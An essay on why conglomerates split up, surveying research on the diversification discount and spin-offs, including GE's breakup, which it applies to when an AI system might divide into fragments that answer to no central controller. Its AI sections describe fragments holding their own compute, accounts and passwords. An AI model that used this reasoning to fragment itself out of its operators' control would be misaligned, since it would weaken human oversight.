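# Why companies split up, and when an AI system might do the same

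## What does it mean for a company, or an AI system, to split?

A conglomerate, or diversified firm, is one company that owns businesses in several industries. General Electric (GE) was long the standard example. A single headquarters ran a jet-engine maker, a maker of hospital scanners and a power-equipment business. Many conglomerates have sold or separated some of their businesses, and economists have spent about forty years working out why. Like a conglomerate, an AI system that does many kinds of work may be controlled by a single decision-maker. The economists' answers also bear on the newer question of when such a system would do better as several systems that do not control each other.

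Conglomerates exist because keeping businesses together has real benefits. Axios' *Why conglomerates break themselves up*, published the week in 2021 that GE, Johnson & Johnson and Toshiba all announced breakups, lists four that such companies used to claim. Managers could apply lessons from one business to another. The same research could help several businesses, since a more accurate way of spinning a machine might improve turbines, jet engines and MRI scanners. A trusted brand helped to sell unrelated products, and steadier cash flows brought a better credit rating and cheaper borrowing. By 2021 these arguments had mostly lost favor. Investors who want a spread of industries can buy an index fund, and large head offices tend to absorb a growing share of overhead while earning nothing. Analysts also often estimate that the parts would be worth more as separate companies than the market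 value of the whole, a gap they call the conglomerate discount.

### The forms of a corporate split

A divestiture is any disposal of a business by its owner. *Corporate Restructuring* (Eckbo and Thorburn, 2013), a survey of the empirical research, describes many breakups as a response to excessive conglomeration. Forms of divestiture differ in who owns the business afterwards and who can give its managers orders.

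The simplest kind of split is the sale of a division. A buyer, usually another company or an investment fund, pays for the business and takes over both ownership and control. The seller keeps the cash. The division often gains no independence, because the buyer's management replaces the seller's.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, defines a spin-off as a parent company's distribution of a subsidiary's shares to the parent's own shareholders, which makes the subsidiary a separate, independent company. The shareholders receive these shares without buying them, usually pro rata, so someone who holds 1% of the parent receives 1% of the distributed shares. At first the same people own both companies, but the parent no longer controls the former subsidiary, whose board now answers directly to the shareholders.

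A partial flotation, or carve-out, is a more limited split, in which the parent sells a minority stake in the business to the public and keeps the rest. KPMG (2026) gives 20 percent as a typical stake and points out that the business then needs everything a public company has, including its own management, board and audit. The parent keeps control because it can still outvote the other shareholders. Tracking stock is more limited still. Investors buy shares whose returns follow one division, but the division remains legally part of the parent. KPMG also describes an "internal separation", in which a group isolates the operations of one business without changing its owner. This raises no cash, and the boundary takes discipline to maintain without a legal buyer on the other side.

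In a court-ordered breakup, the decision to split comes from outside the company. The decree in the Department of Justice's case against AT&T required the company to transfer its local telephone operations, either by spinning them off to its shareholders or by disposing of them in some other way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Divestiture*, this created a new AT&T and seven independent regional holding companies on 1 January 1984. Shares can therefore move exactly as they do in a voluntary spin-off, but the company is not free to call off the split.

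### General Electric, 2021 to 2024

On 9 November 2021, GE announced that it would split into three public companies, for aviation, healthcare and energy (GE, 2021). It completed the healthcare spin-off on 3 January 2023, distributing about 80.1% of GE HealthCare's shares and keeping the other 19.9%, which it sold over the next two years. On 2 April 2024, it distributed all the shares of GE Vernova, the energy company. Shareholders received one Vernova share for every four GE shares (Lapides, *GE Vernova Completes Spin-off*). The rest of GE became GE Aerospace, which also kept some remnants of GE's former financial operations, including a closed insurance business and a portfolio of Polish mortgages.

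The announcement gave six reasons. Each company would have:

- closer operational focus and accountability
- capital allocation suited to its own industry
- freedom to pursue its own growth opportunities
- a board that knew the field
- careers and incentives tied to the business
- a distinct appeal to investors

The list GE published on the day of its breakup shows what its managers thought a split could do, but it is weak evidence that the benefits arrived. Only some of those benefits require a split. A headquarters could in principle give its divisions more focus, or allocate capital to suit each industry, while keeping them all in one company. But a division must be a separate company to have a board that answers to its own shareholders, or a share price that reflects only jet engines.

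GE expected one-time costs of about $2 billion, plus less than $0.5 billion in tax. Two later annual reports, GE (2024) and GE Aerospace (2026), show pre-tax separation costs of roughly $970 million in 2022, $1 billion in 2023, $600 million in 2024 and $200 million in 2025, including the amounts specific to the two departing businesses. The total is about $2.8 billion, some 40% above the $2 billion forecast, although tax was a net benefit in each year. The money went largely on employee costs, professional fees, and the functions and computer systems that each company now needed for itself. The total equals about 4% of GE's 2023 revenue. It excludes separate restructuring charges and the permanent expense of running three head offices instead of one.

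### Three arrangements of an AI system

An AI system is consolidated if a single decision-maker controls its resources and actions, however many copies or modules it runs. For example, a thousand copies of a model directed by the same planner form a consolidated system, but two copies do not if neither can overrule the other.

A system that runs a drug-discovery programme and a shipping business could do everything as one process, with a single line of reasoning and a single memory for both. The centre could also delegate the shipping work to a sub-agent, which is a separate run of the same model or of another one, and give it a budget and instructions. The sub-agent might work for weeks without hearing from the centre, but the centre could still overrule it, reassign the work or shut it down. The system splits, in the sense used here, only under fragmentation, when the centre gives up those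 powers. The shipping part then holds its own computing budget, accounts and passwords, and doesn't have to follow instructions from the drug-discovery part.

A consolidated system can run as a single undivided process or delegate work to sub-agents. An experiment in which a team of sub-agents beats a single agent compares these two arrangements, so it can show that dividing the work is better. Even a large advantage for the team would not settle whether the agents should also be independent of central control.

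Dividing an AI system is also different from breaking up an AI company. A court could separate a company's chip business from its model business without changing how the model's agents answer to their centre. A company could also set up two AI systems that cannot overrule each other without changing its own shares, board or managers. What follows is only about dividing the system.

### Four dimensions of independence

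A part of a company or AI system can be independent in at least four ways. It is independent in control if nothing else in the system can overrule, reassign or end it. It is independent in resources if it holds money, computing power and access rights that the other parts cannot withdraw. It is independent in information if it has information the others lack and can withhold it, and independent in aims if it works for its own results rather than those of the whole.

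Companies often separate in control without fully separating in resources. GE Vernova has been independent in control since the day of its spin-off, but separating its resources has taken years longer. It started with $4.2 billion in cash, including $515 million that GE contributed. At the end of 2025, GE Aerospace still provided guarantees and similar support for about $8.3 billion of Vernova's obligations. If Vernova failed to perform a contract covered by that support, GE Aerospace might have to pay and then seek reimbursement. The amount covered had fallen by more than 87% in two years, and most of the rest should expire by the end of 2030. The two companies also still sold each other services under a transitional agreement and had a trademark licence between them.

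The AT&T decree deliberately made the same distinction. It prohibited joint ownership of telephone facilities but let the separated companies share equipment through leases, provided that each local company kept control over its own local service. The drafters evidently thought that a company could depend on another's equipment and still run its own business.

Other units are separate in some respects but still controlled from the centre. A partly floated subsidiary has its own board and audited accounts, but the parent still controls it. A sub-agent may see only the files the centre gave it and produce working notes the centre never reads, so its information is fairly independent of the centre's, but the centre still has full control of it. Aims can also diverge within a firm. A division manager whose bonus depends on the division's profit may fight for money that would do more good elsewhere,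 even though headquarters could dismiss him tomorrow. Economists call the resulting loss an agency cost, which arises when people act on behalf of others whose aims differ from their own.

The opposite case matters more for AI and has no close parallel among companies. Two fragments of one AI system could split in control and resources, with separate budgets and neither taking orders from the other, but still have nearly identical aims and make the same mistakes because they came from the same training. Arguments for splitting that depend on variety, or on one part checking another, would fail for such a pair.

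A split can take control away from the centre without taking it away from the owners. After a spin-off, the shareholders still own both companies, but the headquarters no longer controls both. An AI system usually has an owner or operator in a position like the shareholders', who might still be able to switch off both fragments when the centre can no longer command either.

### The test for a split

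A split has to beat two rivals. Let U be the value of the work when one undivided process does it, D its value under delegation and F its value under fragmentation. Each figure is net of coordination cost, which is the time, messages, computation and errors that go into making separate parts work together. Let S be the one-off cost of separation. Fragmentation is worthwhile only if

F − S > U and F − S > D.

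All the values are measured against the aims the system served before it split. Otherwise, a fragment that did well by a new aim of its own would count as a success.

The second inequality matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is 100, D is 112, F is 115 and S is 5. Fragmentation then yields 110 after subtracting S, which is better than the undivided process at 100 but worse than delegation at 112, so the system should delegate. Most of the apparent gain from splitting came from dividing the work, which the centre could have done without giving up control. The inequality also leaves out that delegation is easier to reverse. A centre that delegates can still fragment later, but it may have no way to reassemble the parts once it has fragmented.

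GE tried something like delegation before it split up. By the time it announced the split, it had pushed decisions down to nearly 30 units with their own profit-and-loss accounts, and it credited the change with better operations and closer customer relationships. Its managers presumably still judged that F − S was larger than D. But nobody can observe what a decentralised GE would have earned had it stayed whole, and nearly all the evidence on corporate breakups lacks this kind of comparison.

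### What the comparison with companies can show

An analogy between firms and AI systems can supply mechanisms for splitting and the conditions under which they operate. For example, *Why Some Big Corporations Must Split Up to Survive* (Andrews, 2022) reports on a study of Hewlett-Packard's 2015 division into a consumer company, which sells personal computers and printers, and a company that builds computing networks for businesses. Robert Burgelman of Stanford and two co-authors conducted 117 hours of interviews with senior HP executives and compared the two sides' patents, products and customers. HP had once had good reason to combine the two sides, because they used many of the same components and served many of the same customers. Then cloud computing let corporate customers rent what they used to buy, and the business side moved towards software and services. Between 2010 and 2014 the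 two sides diverged sharply, and keeping them together brought fewer benefits and put a greater burden on HP's leadership. Burgelman compares the outcome to the formation of new species, because the two businesses' environments had become so different that one chief executive could no longer devise a workable strategy for both.

That explanation of HP's split gives an AI system a reason to split only if the system's tasks diverge in the same way and overseeing them is comparably difficult to what HP's executives faced. Both conditions can be checked for a given system.

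We cannot use how often companies split, or how often their splits succeed, to estimate the odds for AI systems. Burgelman and his colleagues studied a single company that had already split. They did not include companies that stayed whole after their businesses drifted apart, so we cannot tell from the study how often divergence leads to a split, or how often a split turns out well. Burgelman's judgement that both HP companies have prospered rests on a sample of two. Larger samples would improve the estimates for companies, but not for AI systems. Even if 60% of spin-offs raised the combined value of the companies involved, that figure would reflect tax rules, executive pay and stock markets, and an AI system might face none of these.

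## Are diversified firms worth less than their parts?

A division has no share price, because only shares in the whole company trade. Anyone who claims that a conglomerate is worth less than its parts must therefore estimate what each part would be worth as a separate company. Most of the dispute over the conglomerate discount is about how to make that estimate.

### The excess-value method

The usual method borrows prices from focused firms, which have a single line of business. For each division, the economist finds the median ratio of value to sales among focused firms in the same industry and multiplies it by the division's sales. Adding up the results gives the conglomerate's imputed value. Then

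excess value = ln(actual value / imputed value),

where actual value is the market value of the shares plus the book value of the debt. A negative number is a discount and a positive one is a premium.

Suppose a company has two divisions, with sales of 60 and 40. Focused firms in the first industry are worth 1.5 times their sales, and those in the second are worth 0.5 times their sales. The company's imputed value is 60 × 1.5 + 40 × 0.5 = 110. If the company is actually worth 95, its excess value is ln(95/110), or about −0.147, a discount of about 14%.

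Most conglomerates already delegate to their divisions, so the calculation is meant to compare delegation (D) with fragmentation (F) in the test for a split. It leaves out the separation cost (S), because most of the focused firms used as the benchmark never had to leave a parent.

*Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance* (Lang and Stulz, 1994) compared firms by Tobin's q, which is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Researchers usually use the value of the assets in the accounts instead of the replacement cost. Throughout the 1980s, diversified firms had a lower q than comparable portfolios of focused firms. The average gap was 0.35 for firms with two reported segments and 0.49 for firms with five or more, according to a review by Klein and Lien (2009), *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy*.

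The best-known estimate comes from Berger and Ofek's *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995). Using 15,287 observations from 1986 to 1991, they estimated that diversification reduced firm value by an average of 13% to 15%. The loss was smaller when a firm's divisions belonged to the same broad industry. They attributed part of the loss to overinvestment and to strong divisions subsidising weak ones.

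### Firms that were cheap before they diversified

The discount is a correlation, which could arise because diversification lowers a firm's value or because firms with low values are more likely to diversify. A company whose main business is declining has good reason to enter another, and its market value would be low whether or not it did. Lang and Stulz had already found that firms that chose to diversify performed worse than firms that did not. If this explains the whole discount, splitting up such a company will not make its parts more valuable.

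Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, tried three statistical corrections for this selection effect. Their data cover American firms from 1978 to 1996 (described in an earlier version, Campa and Kedia 1999). One correction compares each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. Another models which firms diversify and adjusts their values accordingly. The discount shrank under every correction and sometimes became a premium.

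*Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, 2000) examines the businesses that diversifying firms buy. Its numerical example shows how a discount can appear even when a merger destroys no value. Firm A has sales of 100 and is worth 115, in line with its industry. Firm T has sales of 65 and is worth 70, or about 1.08 times sales, while the median focused firm in its industry is worth 1.25 times sales. T therefore already has a discount of about 15% when A buys it at the market price. The merged company is worth 185, the sum of the two, but its imputed value, calculated from the industry multiples, is about 196, so its excess value is −6%.

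Real acquisitions followed much the same pattern. Graham and colleagues studied 286 purchases of one listed company by another between 1980 and 1995. The buyers' excess value fell by about 6% over the two years around the purchase. The existing discount of the companies they bought, which averaged 9% in their last year of independence, explained most of that fall. Few of these purchases added a new reported segment, so the researchers also examined single-segment firms that did add one. These firms' excess value went from about zero to −13%, and the purchase of already discounted businesses explained about half of the drop. This second result is less certain because the researchers had to estimate the acquired businesses' earlier value from similar companies.

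At least one study found a loss of value that selection can't easily explain. *Does diversification destroy value?*, a conference paper from 2001, uses changes that the firms did not choose. Investment in an industry rises and falls for reasons outside any one conglomerate, so a firm's divisions can become less alike without any decision by its managers. When that happened, the firm's value fell. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the raw discount, but it concerns divisions that become less alike, as HP's did, and is weaker evidence on whether an average conglomerate would gain from a split.

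### What counts as a part, and what to compare it with

All these calculations depend on how a company divides itself up in its accounts. Under the American rules of the time, firms had to report only the segments that made up at least 10% of sales, assets or profits, and managers had considerable freedom in grouping their activities. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, replaced these segments with census records of individual workplaces, which she grouped by industry in the same way for every firm. Her sample covered 1989 to 1996 and had 12,708 firm-years, each being one firm observed in one year. The average firm reported 1.7 segments but had 7.9 business units by the census count. About 64% of the observations looked like single-business firms in the accounts, but only 21% did in the census.

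Diversified firms had a discount of 0.18 in Tobin's q when Villalonga used reported segments, but the same firms had a premium of 0.28 when she used census units. There were few true single-business firms to use as benchmarks, so she often had to compare a unit with a very broad sector. When she dropped the firms most affected by this, the premium fell to 0.18.

She gives two possible reasons for the reversal. The census counts separately many closely related businesses that company accounts combine, and related diversification may add value while unrelated diversification destroys it. Firms may also group their activities in their accounts in ways that make them look worse than focused rivals. She could not rule out either reason. If the first is right, the discount applies mainly to conglomerates in the strict sense, whose businesses are largely unrelated.

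The benchmark firms may also differ from the divisions in ways unrelated to diversification. Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, applied the traditional method to 102,497 observations from 1977 to 2016 and found the familiar discount of about 11%. But the diversified firms had roughly 15 times the sales of the focused firms used as benchmarks and were 3.5 times as old. Large, old firms are worth less per dollar of sales whatever their structure. A firm with sales of about $400 million was typically worth 1.60 times sales, and a firm with $200 million 1.78 times, so comparing one $400 million company with two half its size produces a 10.7% discount from size alone.

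To test this, Hund and colleagues replaced each diversified firm with a focused firm of similar sales and repeated the calculation. These focused firms had nothing to split, yet they showed a "discount" of 10.6%. The diversified firms showed a discount of 15.2%, but the extra discount was concentrated among very small ones. Above the median of $250 million in sales, the difference was not statistically significant. When they compared diversified firms with focused firms of similar sales and age, the discount disappeared. In their main version of this comparison, they did not match firms by industry. They defend this choice on the grounds that a conglomerate's daily share returns follow those of firms matched on size and age more than twice as closely as those of its industry benchmarks.

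Splitting a $400 million firm would create smaller firms, so if small firms are worth more per dollar of sales simply because they are small, the owners would still gain from the split. Hund and colleagues prefer the explanation that investors pay more for young, small firms because their growth is uncertain and might be very high. On that view, a division that has made turbines for sixty years would not gain a start-up's valuation by leaving its parent.

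### Why a good decision can lower the average

Even if diversified firms really are worth less than focused ones, that may not mean anyone has made a mistake. Managers have limited time and only so many good ideas for any one business. They use the best opportunities first, and later ones bring in less. A firm that has run out of good projects in its main business may be right to enter another, even if it will be only moderately good at it.

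Suppose a firm has invested 100 in its main business and earns 20 a year. Investors want a return of 10%, so they value the firm at 200, and its q is 2.0. Another 100 in the same business would earn only 5, but it would earn 12 in a second industry, so the firm invests there. It now earns 32 a year on assets of 200 and is worth 320, so its q has fallen to 1.6. The new business cost 100 and is worth 120, so the owners have gained 20.

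If specialists in the second industry also have a q of 2.0, the imputed value is 400 and the firm has a discount of 20%. Splitting it would not recover the missing 80 unless the new company also got better managers, because the second business is worth 120 under its current managers. Evidence from factories fits this account. Maksimovic and Phillips, cited by Graham and colleagues, found that most conglomerates grew much as they would if they were making the best use of their resources.

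John Matsusaka's model of diversification as a search leads to a similar conclusion. In the model, a firm whose value is declining tries out new businesses until it finds some that suit its abilities. Diversified firms have lower valuations on average because firms start searching when they are doing badly, even though searching may be their best option.

### Valuing the divisions directly

If bad acquisitions caused the discount, a conglomerate's outlying businesses should be worth less, relative to independent peers, than its original core. Boguth, Duchin and Simutin (2016), in *Dissecting Conglomerates*, checked this by estimating the value of divisions from the prices of conglomerates. Suppose one conglomerate has sales of 1 in each of two industries and is worth 3, while another has sales of 2 in the first industry and 1 in the second and is worth 5. The second conglomerate has one more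 unit of sales in the first industry and is worth 2 more, so the market must value a unit of sales at 2 in the first industry and 1 in the second. With hundreds of conglomerates, no set of values fits them all exactly, so the researchers used a regression based on medians to find the best fit, then compared the resulting values with those of independent firms.

Core divisions had a discount of 23%, compared with only 11% for peripheral ones. This is about what Matsusaka's model predicts, and the opposite of what the bad-acquisition explanation predicts. Industry averages ranged from a discount of 56% to a premium of 19%. Divisions in energy, high technology and healthcare had the lowest values relative to independent firms, while those in consumer nondurables and telecommunications had premiums. Divisions in industries that need little capital had a discount of 29%, while those in capital-intensive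 industries had a premium of 11%. Belonging to a conglomerate also seemed to be worth more in weak industries than in strong ones, presumably because a parent can supply money when outside finance is hard to get.

An average discount hides nearly all of this variation. A conglomerate might own a mine that is better off inside it and a software business that would be better off outside. The method doesn't remove the selection problem, though, because a division that the market values below its independent rivals may have been a weaker business all along.

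German data support the same conclusion. Eulerich and Fligge (2024), in *Reevaluating the conglomerate discount in Germany*, studied listed firms from 2000 to 2019 and found a discount of 7.9% to 11.5% with several versions of the traditional method. They then used a two-stage method that keeps only the part of diversification that outside circumstances can predict, and the discount disappeared in every version. They also found no discount with a later form of the method that Boguth and colleagues developed. The earlier estimates they surveyed range from 1% to 34%, and some differ widely even for the same country. These estimates vary too much to rely on a 15% conglomerate discount when planning.

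### Unrelated businesses have become less of a burden

Most of the famous estimates use data from the 1980s and 1990s. Schommer, Richter and Karna (2019), in *Does the Diversification–Firm Performance Relationship Change Over Time?*, combined 267 studies, with 387 separate estimates and more than 150,000 firm-level observations collected between 1950 and 2011. They converted each estimate into a correlation between diversification and performance, counting both accounting results and market values as performance. The averages by decade were:

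| Data from | Related businesses | Unrelated businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| 1980s | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| 1990s | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 2000 or later | −0.01 | −0.02 |

None of the correlations for related businesses differs from zero at the usual 5% level. For unrelated businesses, the correlation was clearly negative in the 1970s, but at −0.15 it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in performance. Since 2000 it has been too small to distinguish from zero, though this result is based on just 13 estimates, so unrelated diversification could still hurt performance slightly.

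Schommer and colleagues think the improvement came about because shareholders, takeovers and competition forced the worst conglomerates to break up, leaving the ones with good managers. It does not mean that running unrelated businesses has become easier. Unrelated diversification did fall over the period, as their explanation requires, but they did not test the causes directly. If they are right, the old discount exaggerates what a typical surviving conglomerate could gain by splitting, because many of the firms with the most to gain have already split.

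### The premium on four technology firms

Some of the world's largest companies now appear to be worth far more than their parts. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, an article from the investment firm Research Affiliates, Beck and Nguyen (2026) estimated an average premium of 70% for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. That comes to about $5.6 trillion across the four.

Beck and Nguyen's calculation resembles the excess-value method. For each line of business, they pooled the American companies that get at least 90% of their sales from it and divided their combined market value by their combined sales to get a multiple. YouTube sold $36 billion of advertising in 2024, and its focused rivals were worth 5.8 times their sales, so YouTube alone would be worth about $209 billion. A company's imputed value is the sum of such figures for all its businesses. The premium over this value might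 reflect savings that the businesses bring each other. For example, iPhones lead their users to Apple Pay at no marketing cost. But doubling the multiples for YouTube and Apple's services would still leave most of the premium unexplained. Beck and Nguyen also suggest that investors expect these companies to benefit from AI, or trust their executives to pick the next successful business.

This premium is weak evidence that diversification creates value, for the same reason that the old discount was weak evidence that it destroys value. These four companies are among the most successful in history, and a sample of such companies will show a premium whether or not their structure helped. When Boguth and colleagues looked at conglomerates in general, they found some of the deepest discounts in high technology. The benchmarks are also poor matches. Amazon's cloud business is compared with Rackspace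 and Dropbox, which are much smaller and may earn much less per dollar of sales. The premium does refute the idea that investors always discount diversified companies.

### What an AI system has instead of a share price

A consolidated AI system has no shares of its own, so nobody can calculate its excess value. Its owner may have a share price, but that price also reflects the owner's buildings, debts, lawsuits and other products.

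A company's shares can be cheap because investors expect the company to earn little or because they demand a higher return for holding the shares, so the price only partly reflects how well the divisions work. Lamont and Polk (2001), in *The Diversification Discount*, found that expected cash flows account for slightly more than half of the variation in excess values, and expected returns for the rest. Expected returns have no obvious equivalent in an AI system that nobody trades.

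The nearest counterpart to the discount is a comparison of performance at equal resources. An experimenter gives a consolidated system and a set of separate systems the same total computing power, time and tools, then scores them on the same tasks. This avoids some of the problems economists face in studying firms, because the experimenter can assign tasks at random. Operators left to themselves might send the messiest work to the consolidated system and then blame its structure for the poor results.

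The other mistakes are still possible. A small specialist system may get more done per unit of computing power than a large general one simply because the first units add the most. Comparing the two would repeat the mismatch that Hund and colleagues found, so both sides of the comparison must have the same total computing power. The score should also be the total value of the work, because a system that uses spare capacity for less rewarding tasks will lower its average while adding to its output, as with the firm that entered a second industry.

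The problems of diversified firms may come from having many units under one head rather than from the variety of their businesses. Klein and Lien point to studies in which firms with many units in a single industry show many of the same effects. An experiment on AI systems can separate the two possible causes by changing the number of sub-agents while keeping the variety of tasks fixed, then doing the reverse. If the number of sub-agents is the problem, the centre could use fewer and keep control of them all.

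## What improves after a split, and does the split cause it?

Comparing conglomerates with focused firms means comparing different businesses. Some economists have avoided this problem by following the same business through a separation. A toy maker has much the same factories and products in its last year inside a food company as in its first year outside, so a change in how it invests is harder to attribute to a poor choice of benchmark. But the parent chose whether and when to split, which may account for some of the apparent improvement.

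### Share prices at the announcement

In February 2001 Canadian Pacific announced that it would spin off four subsidiaries, including its railway and an oil company, and keep its hotels. Its shares rose by almost 11% that day. To separate the effect of such news from general movements in the market, economists calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM),

where R is the return on the share, M is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe how the share has usually moved with the market. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8%.

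*Value Creation Through Spin-Offs* (Veld and Veld-Merkoulova, 2008) combined 26 studies of spin-off announcements and found an average abnormal return of 3.02%. The studies' figures ranged from 1.32% to 5.56%, apart from one British study that found no significant effect. Returns vary much more between individual companies. *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs* (Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein, 2002) examined 160 American spin-offs and found a mean abnormal return of 3.9% over two days and a median of 2.23%. Nearly a third of the parent companies did no better than the market.

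*The impact of formal and informal institutions on stock market reactions* (Arte and Vähämaa, April 2026) provides the most recent pooled estimate. It converts the results of 144 studies of divestitures into correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The average for spin-offs was 0.189, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.110 to 0.267. About 90% of the variation among the spin-off estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one split. The pooled studies appeared between 1983 and 2022, too early to cover the outcome of GE's breakup.

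A 3% gain is small compared with the 15% to 18% rise needed to close the conglomerate discount, which Berger and Ofek estimated at 13% to 15%. But a spin-off usually removes only part of a company. The units that Gertner and colleagues studied held about 24% of the combined assets on average. If value is roughly proportional to assets, a 3% gain on the whole company equals about 12% of the departing unit's value.

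Shareholders can also gain without anyone doing better work. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova found higher returns where a spin-off brought tax or regulatory advantages. For example, a parent might spin off a utility whose prices a regulator controls. The utility can then no longer draw on the parent's other profits, which may strengthen its case for raising rates. In that case, customers pay for the shareholders' gain through their bills. Investors may also see what each business is worth once it has its own share price and accounts, which raises the price of an undervalued company even if the businesses run as before. None of these gains would count towards F in the test for a split, which measures the value of the work.

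Veld and Veld-Merkoulova found that companies that later withdrew their spin-offs had higher returns at the announcement than companies that completed them. This is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the announcement return measures the benefits of separation. They did not expect the result and do not explain it. Perhaps some announcements attract a bidder for the whole company, or lead investors to believe that the managers are finally willing to make changes.

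One advantage of the announcement return over other measures is that investors should already have subtracted the separation costs they expect, so it is closer to F − S than to F. The return doesn't reflect unforeseen costs, such as the overrun on GE's breakup.

### Splits that increase focus

Investors seem to value a spin-off more when the departing business is unlike what remains. *Firm performance and focus* (Desai and Jain, 1999) compared spin-offs that increased the parent's focus with those that didn't, in a sample of 155 from 1975 to 1991. Returns were significantly larger for the focus-increasing group, both at the announcement and over the following years. Daley, Mehrotra and Sivakumar (1997) had already found that announcement returns were larger when the departing unit was in a different industry from the parent.

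Veld and Merkoulova (2004), in *Do spin-offs really create value?*, found that completed European spin-offs had an average abnormal return of 3.57% if they increased focus and 0.76% if they did not. The means were much closer in the sample that Gertner and colleagues used, at 4.2% for unrelated units and 3.3% for related ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. They classified businesses by reading annual reports and news articles instead of relying on industry codes. For example, they counted the brewer Anheuser-Busch and its bread-making subsidiary as unrelated, but hotels and casino hotels as related.

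Selection is less likely to explain this finding than to explain the average return, because every company in the comparison chose to split. A trait they all share, such as impatient shareholders, cannot explain why one group gained more than the other. The two groups may still differ in other ways, but the finding fits the evidence on valuations, where unrelated businesses were the ones that seemed to do badly under one owner.

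### Returns in later years

Early studies reported that parents and their former subsidiaries beat the market for years after the split, but Veld and Veld-Merkoulova concluded that this result disappears in later studies with better statistical tests. Veld and Merkoulova found that European parents and subsidiaries mostly did no better than matching firms. For divestitures of all kinds, Arte and Vähämaa put the long-term correlation at 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Corporate spin offs and shareholders wealth* (2023), a review of 89 works, reports that researchers agree about the gains at the announcement but still dispute where they come from and what happens to the shares later.

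A split can bring benefits even when the shares do not outperform afterwards. If investors judge those benefits correctly on the day of the announcement, the price rises then, and a shareholder who buys a month later should earn only an ordinary return. The later studies do count against the claim that splits bring large benefits that investors are slow to notice.

### How a unit invests before and after

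Share prices reflect what investors expect. To see what managers do differently, Gertner and colleagues studied how separated units spent money on buildings and equipment. They started with 324 spin-offs between 1981 and 1996 and kept the 160 in which the parent went directly from owning all of the unit to owning none of it. A newly independent company's first annual report includes accounts for its last years inside the parent, so they could compare the same business before and after the split. A spin-off raises no cash, so a windfall can't explain a change in spending.

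The researchers asked whether a unit's investment became more sensitive to opportunities after the split, meaning that it spent more when its industry had good prospects and less when it had poor ones. They measured prospects by Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the value of its assets. If investors value toy makers at twice the cost of their assets, a new toy factory should usually be worth more than it costs to build. If q is below one, it probably won't be. For each unit, the researchers used the median q of independent firms in its industry. For Kenner Parker Toys, which General Mills spun off in 1985, that was the median q of independent toy makers.

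In simplified form, they estimated

investment / assets = a + b × q + c × (q × Before) + other terms,

where Before is 1 in the three years before the split and 0 in the three years after. The sensitivity of investment to q is therefore b after the split and b + c before it. When they allowed for the profits of the unit and its parent, b was 0.026 and c was −0.018, so sensitivity rose from 0.008 to 0.026. Without the profit terms the estimates pointed the same way, but the change was not statistically significant.

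Suppose a unit has $100 million in assets and invests $8.2 million a year. When its industry's q rises by a typical amount, from 1.41 to 1.62, the unit invests about $170,000 more if it is still a division and about $560,000 more if it is independent. The whole improvement came from the 90 units unrelated to their parents. Before the split, their investment hardly responded to q. Afterward, a typical rise in q went with 11.5% more investment. The 70 related units showed no improvement by this measure.

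On average, the units invested at almost the same rate relative to their industries before and after the split. But among unrelated units, 24 of the 32 in high-q industries increased their investment relative to their industry, and 34 of the 54 in low-q industries cut it.

Investment might also follow q because a high share price makes it easier to raise money, and independent companies can therefore spend freely only when investors are enthusiastic. Gertner and colleagues consider this unlikely because companies raise little of their money by issuing shares, and because the improvement was concentrated among spin-offs whose announcements investors had welcomed. Investors probably would not have welcomed a split they expected to leave the unit short of funds.

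*Internal capital markets and investment policy* (Ahn and Denis, 2004) studied 106 spin-offs over the same years. Before the split, the companies were worth less than comparable focused firms, a gap known as the conglomerate discount, and invested less in their high-q businesses than those firms did. After the split, investment efficiency rose and the discount disappeared. The more a company's investment efficiency improved, the more its relative value tended to rise, as one would expect if misdirected investment had caused part of the discount. But another factor, such as better management, could have improved both.

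Ahn's doctoral dissertation, *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision*, traced most of the improvement to more spending in high-q businesses. He found little sign that low-q businesses had been getting too much. He suggests that the parents' debt and dividend policies suited their core business but left promising units elsewhere short of cash. After the split, high-q companies paid less in interest and dividends and had more to invest. If he is right, a parent could get much of the gain by giving its promising divisions larger budgets instead of spinning them off.

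### The businesses that stay behind

The parent usually keeps several businesses after a spin-off, and its headquarters still has to divide money among them. In *Corporate Spinoffs and Capital Allocation Decisions*, Feldman examined 228 spin-offs by 196 large American companies between 1995 and 2009. She left out the departing businesses and measured how closely investment in the remaining ones followed their industries' q. She compared these companies with firms that had similar assets, sales, profits and market value but had not spun off a business.

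The parents' investment became more sensitive to q relative to the comparison firms. Over the three years, a typical rise in q went with extra investment equal to 1.8% of a business's assets, compared with average investment of 7%. The extra investment was largest in the first year, at 3.3% of assets, then fell to 1.8% in the second and was no longer statistically significant in the third. The three-year estimate for the parents alone was 0.9% of assets, so changes at the comparison firms seem to account for about half of the relative improvement.

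Feldman explains this by managers' limited attention. With one fewer business to oversee, they can study the others' prospects more carefully, until acquisitions, new executives and changing markets distract them again. She found no significant difference in industry q, investment or size between the businesses the parents split off and those they kept, which makes it less likely that the parents simply got rid of their most difficult businesses.

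The fading is consistent with her explanation, but it also suggests a less favourable one. Feldman points out that preparing a spin-off takes up a great deal of senior managers' time, leaving less for routine work such as allocating capital. Part of the improvement may therefore be a recovery from the disruption caused by preparing for the split.

Feldman also predicted that companies with a moderate number of businesses would gain the most, because those with very few already have attention to spare and those with very many remain stretched after losing one. Her estimates support only part of this. The coefficient is 0.058 on the number of businesses and −0.015 on its square, so the gain should peak at 0.058 / (2 × 0.015), or about 1.9 businesses, although she puts the peak at 3.87. The companies in this test had between two and seven businesses, so on these figures the gain shrinks as the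 number of businesses rises.

### Would these firms have improved anyway?

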